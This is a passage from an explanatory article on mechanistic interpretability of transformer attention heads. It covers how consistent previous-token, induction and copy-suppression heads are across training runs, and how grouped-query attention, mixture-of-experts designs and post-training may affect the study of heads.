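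This measure compares attention, so it can overstate or understate how similar two heads are in function. If two heads each give 90% of their attention to the first token and 10% to a different word, their cosine similarity is about 0.99, although the 10% may be the only part that affects the prediction. A copying head and a suppressing head that attend to the same name would also match perfectly. But two runs might divide the same work between heads differently, so that no head has a close match even though the layer as a whole does the same thing. Bali and colleagues found that the residual stream is much more stable than the individual heads, as we would expect in that case.

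Studies that look for a particular kind of head find more agreement. According to *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025), previous-token heads emerge at nearly the same time in different training runs of the same Pythia model, typically after about 1,000 steps, or 2 billion tokens. But the layer they appear in varies from run to run, and even more from model to model, so what a head does in one run is a poor guide to what the head with the same number does in another.

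Wang, Hoogland and colleagues retrained their two-layer model and found previous-token and induction heads each time, but the number of heads varied. Two of the runs had two of each kind, and two had only one of each. The six runs of Xu's small model with the code words were similar.

For copy suppression, the closest evidence of this kind comes from models that Stanford researchers trained using the GPT-2 design and several random seeds. McDougall and colleagues found some of their strongest negative heads in these models, so L10H7 is unlikely to be an accident of OpenAI's training run. The papers don't report how many suppressors each run developed, or how much of each head's behaviour is copy suppression.

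### Newer designs and further training

Many newer models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share the same keys and values to save memory. Each head still has its own query matrix and its own output matrix. In Llama-3.1 8B, for example, four heads share each set. If h is one of the heads in a group, its OV circuit is

W_OV of head h = (W_V shared by the group, then W_O of head h)

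All four heads read the same information from a position, so they can differ only in how much they attend to that position and in what they write. As this would suggest, Elhelo and Geva found that heads in the same group often implement the same or similar relations. A group might therefore be a more natural unit than a head. Possibly, a group could also contain a copying head and a suppressing head that read the same information and write it with opposite signs.

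Mixture-of-experts models change the MLP layers but not the attention heads. OLMoE has 64 small MLPs, called experts, in each layer and sends each token to eight of them. This routing could still affect how researchers study heads. McDougall and colleagues represented each token by the output of the first MLP layer, computed without context. In a mixture-of-experts model, the choice of experts can depend on what the first attention layer has added, so one vector per token may be a worse approximation.

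Xu proposes that mixture-of-experts models build more of their abilities on previous-token heads, because those heads mattered most to OLMoE on three of the four tasks. Xu acknowledges that three results from one model are a small basis for this. One of the three is nearly a tie. On the task about years, ablating the previous-token heads lowered accuracy by 6.0 points and ablating the heads that attend to the first year lowered it by 4.6, but the order reverses if the effect is measured in logits. Previous-token heads also mattered most to each of the two ordinary models on one of the four tasks.

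Post-training may matter more, because it changes the objective. After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further to follow instructions or solve problems, often by rewarding whole answers. A head's usefulness then no longer depends on how much it helps predict the next token of web text. A good answer may have to repeat a name or a line of code exactly, so this training could weaken a head that opposes copying. It could also leave the head unchanged, since small changes elsewhere in the model might be enough.

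The available evidence suggests that heads keep their functions when a model is trained further, but it is indirect. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* reports that chat-trained models keep the retrieval heads of the models they came from. Xu studied a GPT-2-type model whose training switched from one collection of English web text to another, and found the same five induction heads before the switch and about half a billion tokens after it. The training objective stayed the same and the text changed only a little, so this is a mild test compared with post-training.

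Most published evidence about heads comes from small open models, because researchers need a model's weights to ablate its heads. The largest model that McDougall and colleagues tested for copy suppression has 13 billion parameters. The largest in Elhelo and Geva's study, Llama-3.1 70B, is still probably far smaller than today's leading systems, most of which have private weights. Anthropic's researchers can study heads in their own models, as they did with Claude Haiku 3.5, but that work describes only a few heads. So we can't tell whether suppression keeps getting weaker as models grow, or whether the largest systems have suppressing heads at all.
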